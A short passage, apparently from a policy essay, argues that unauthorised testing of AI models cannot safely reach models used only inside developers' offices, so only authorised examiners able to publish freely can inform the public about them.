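Unauthorised testing can solve only part of this problem. It can expose a failed safeguard in a product on sale or a dangerous ability in open weights, but it can't reach a model that runs only inside its developer's offices unless the tester breaks in. An intruder who could test Model 2 might also be able to copy it, and would have no duty to contain the copy. No safe harbour could reasonably cover such a break-in. Only people whom the developer or the law lets in can examine internal models safely,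 and they can inform the public only if the developer can't stop them from publishing.
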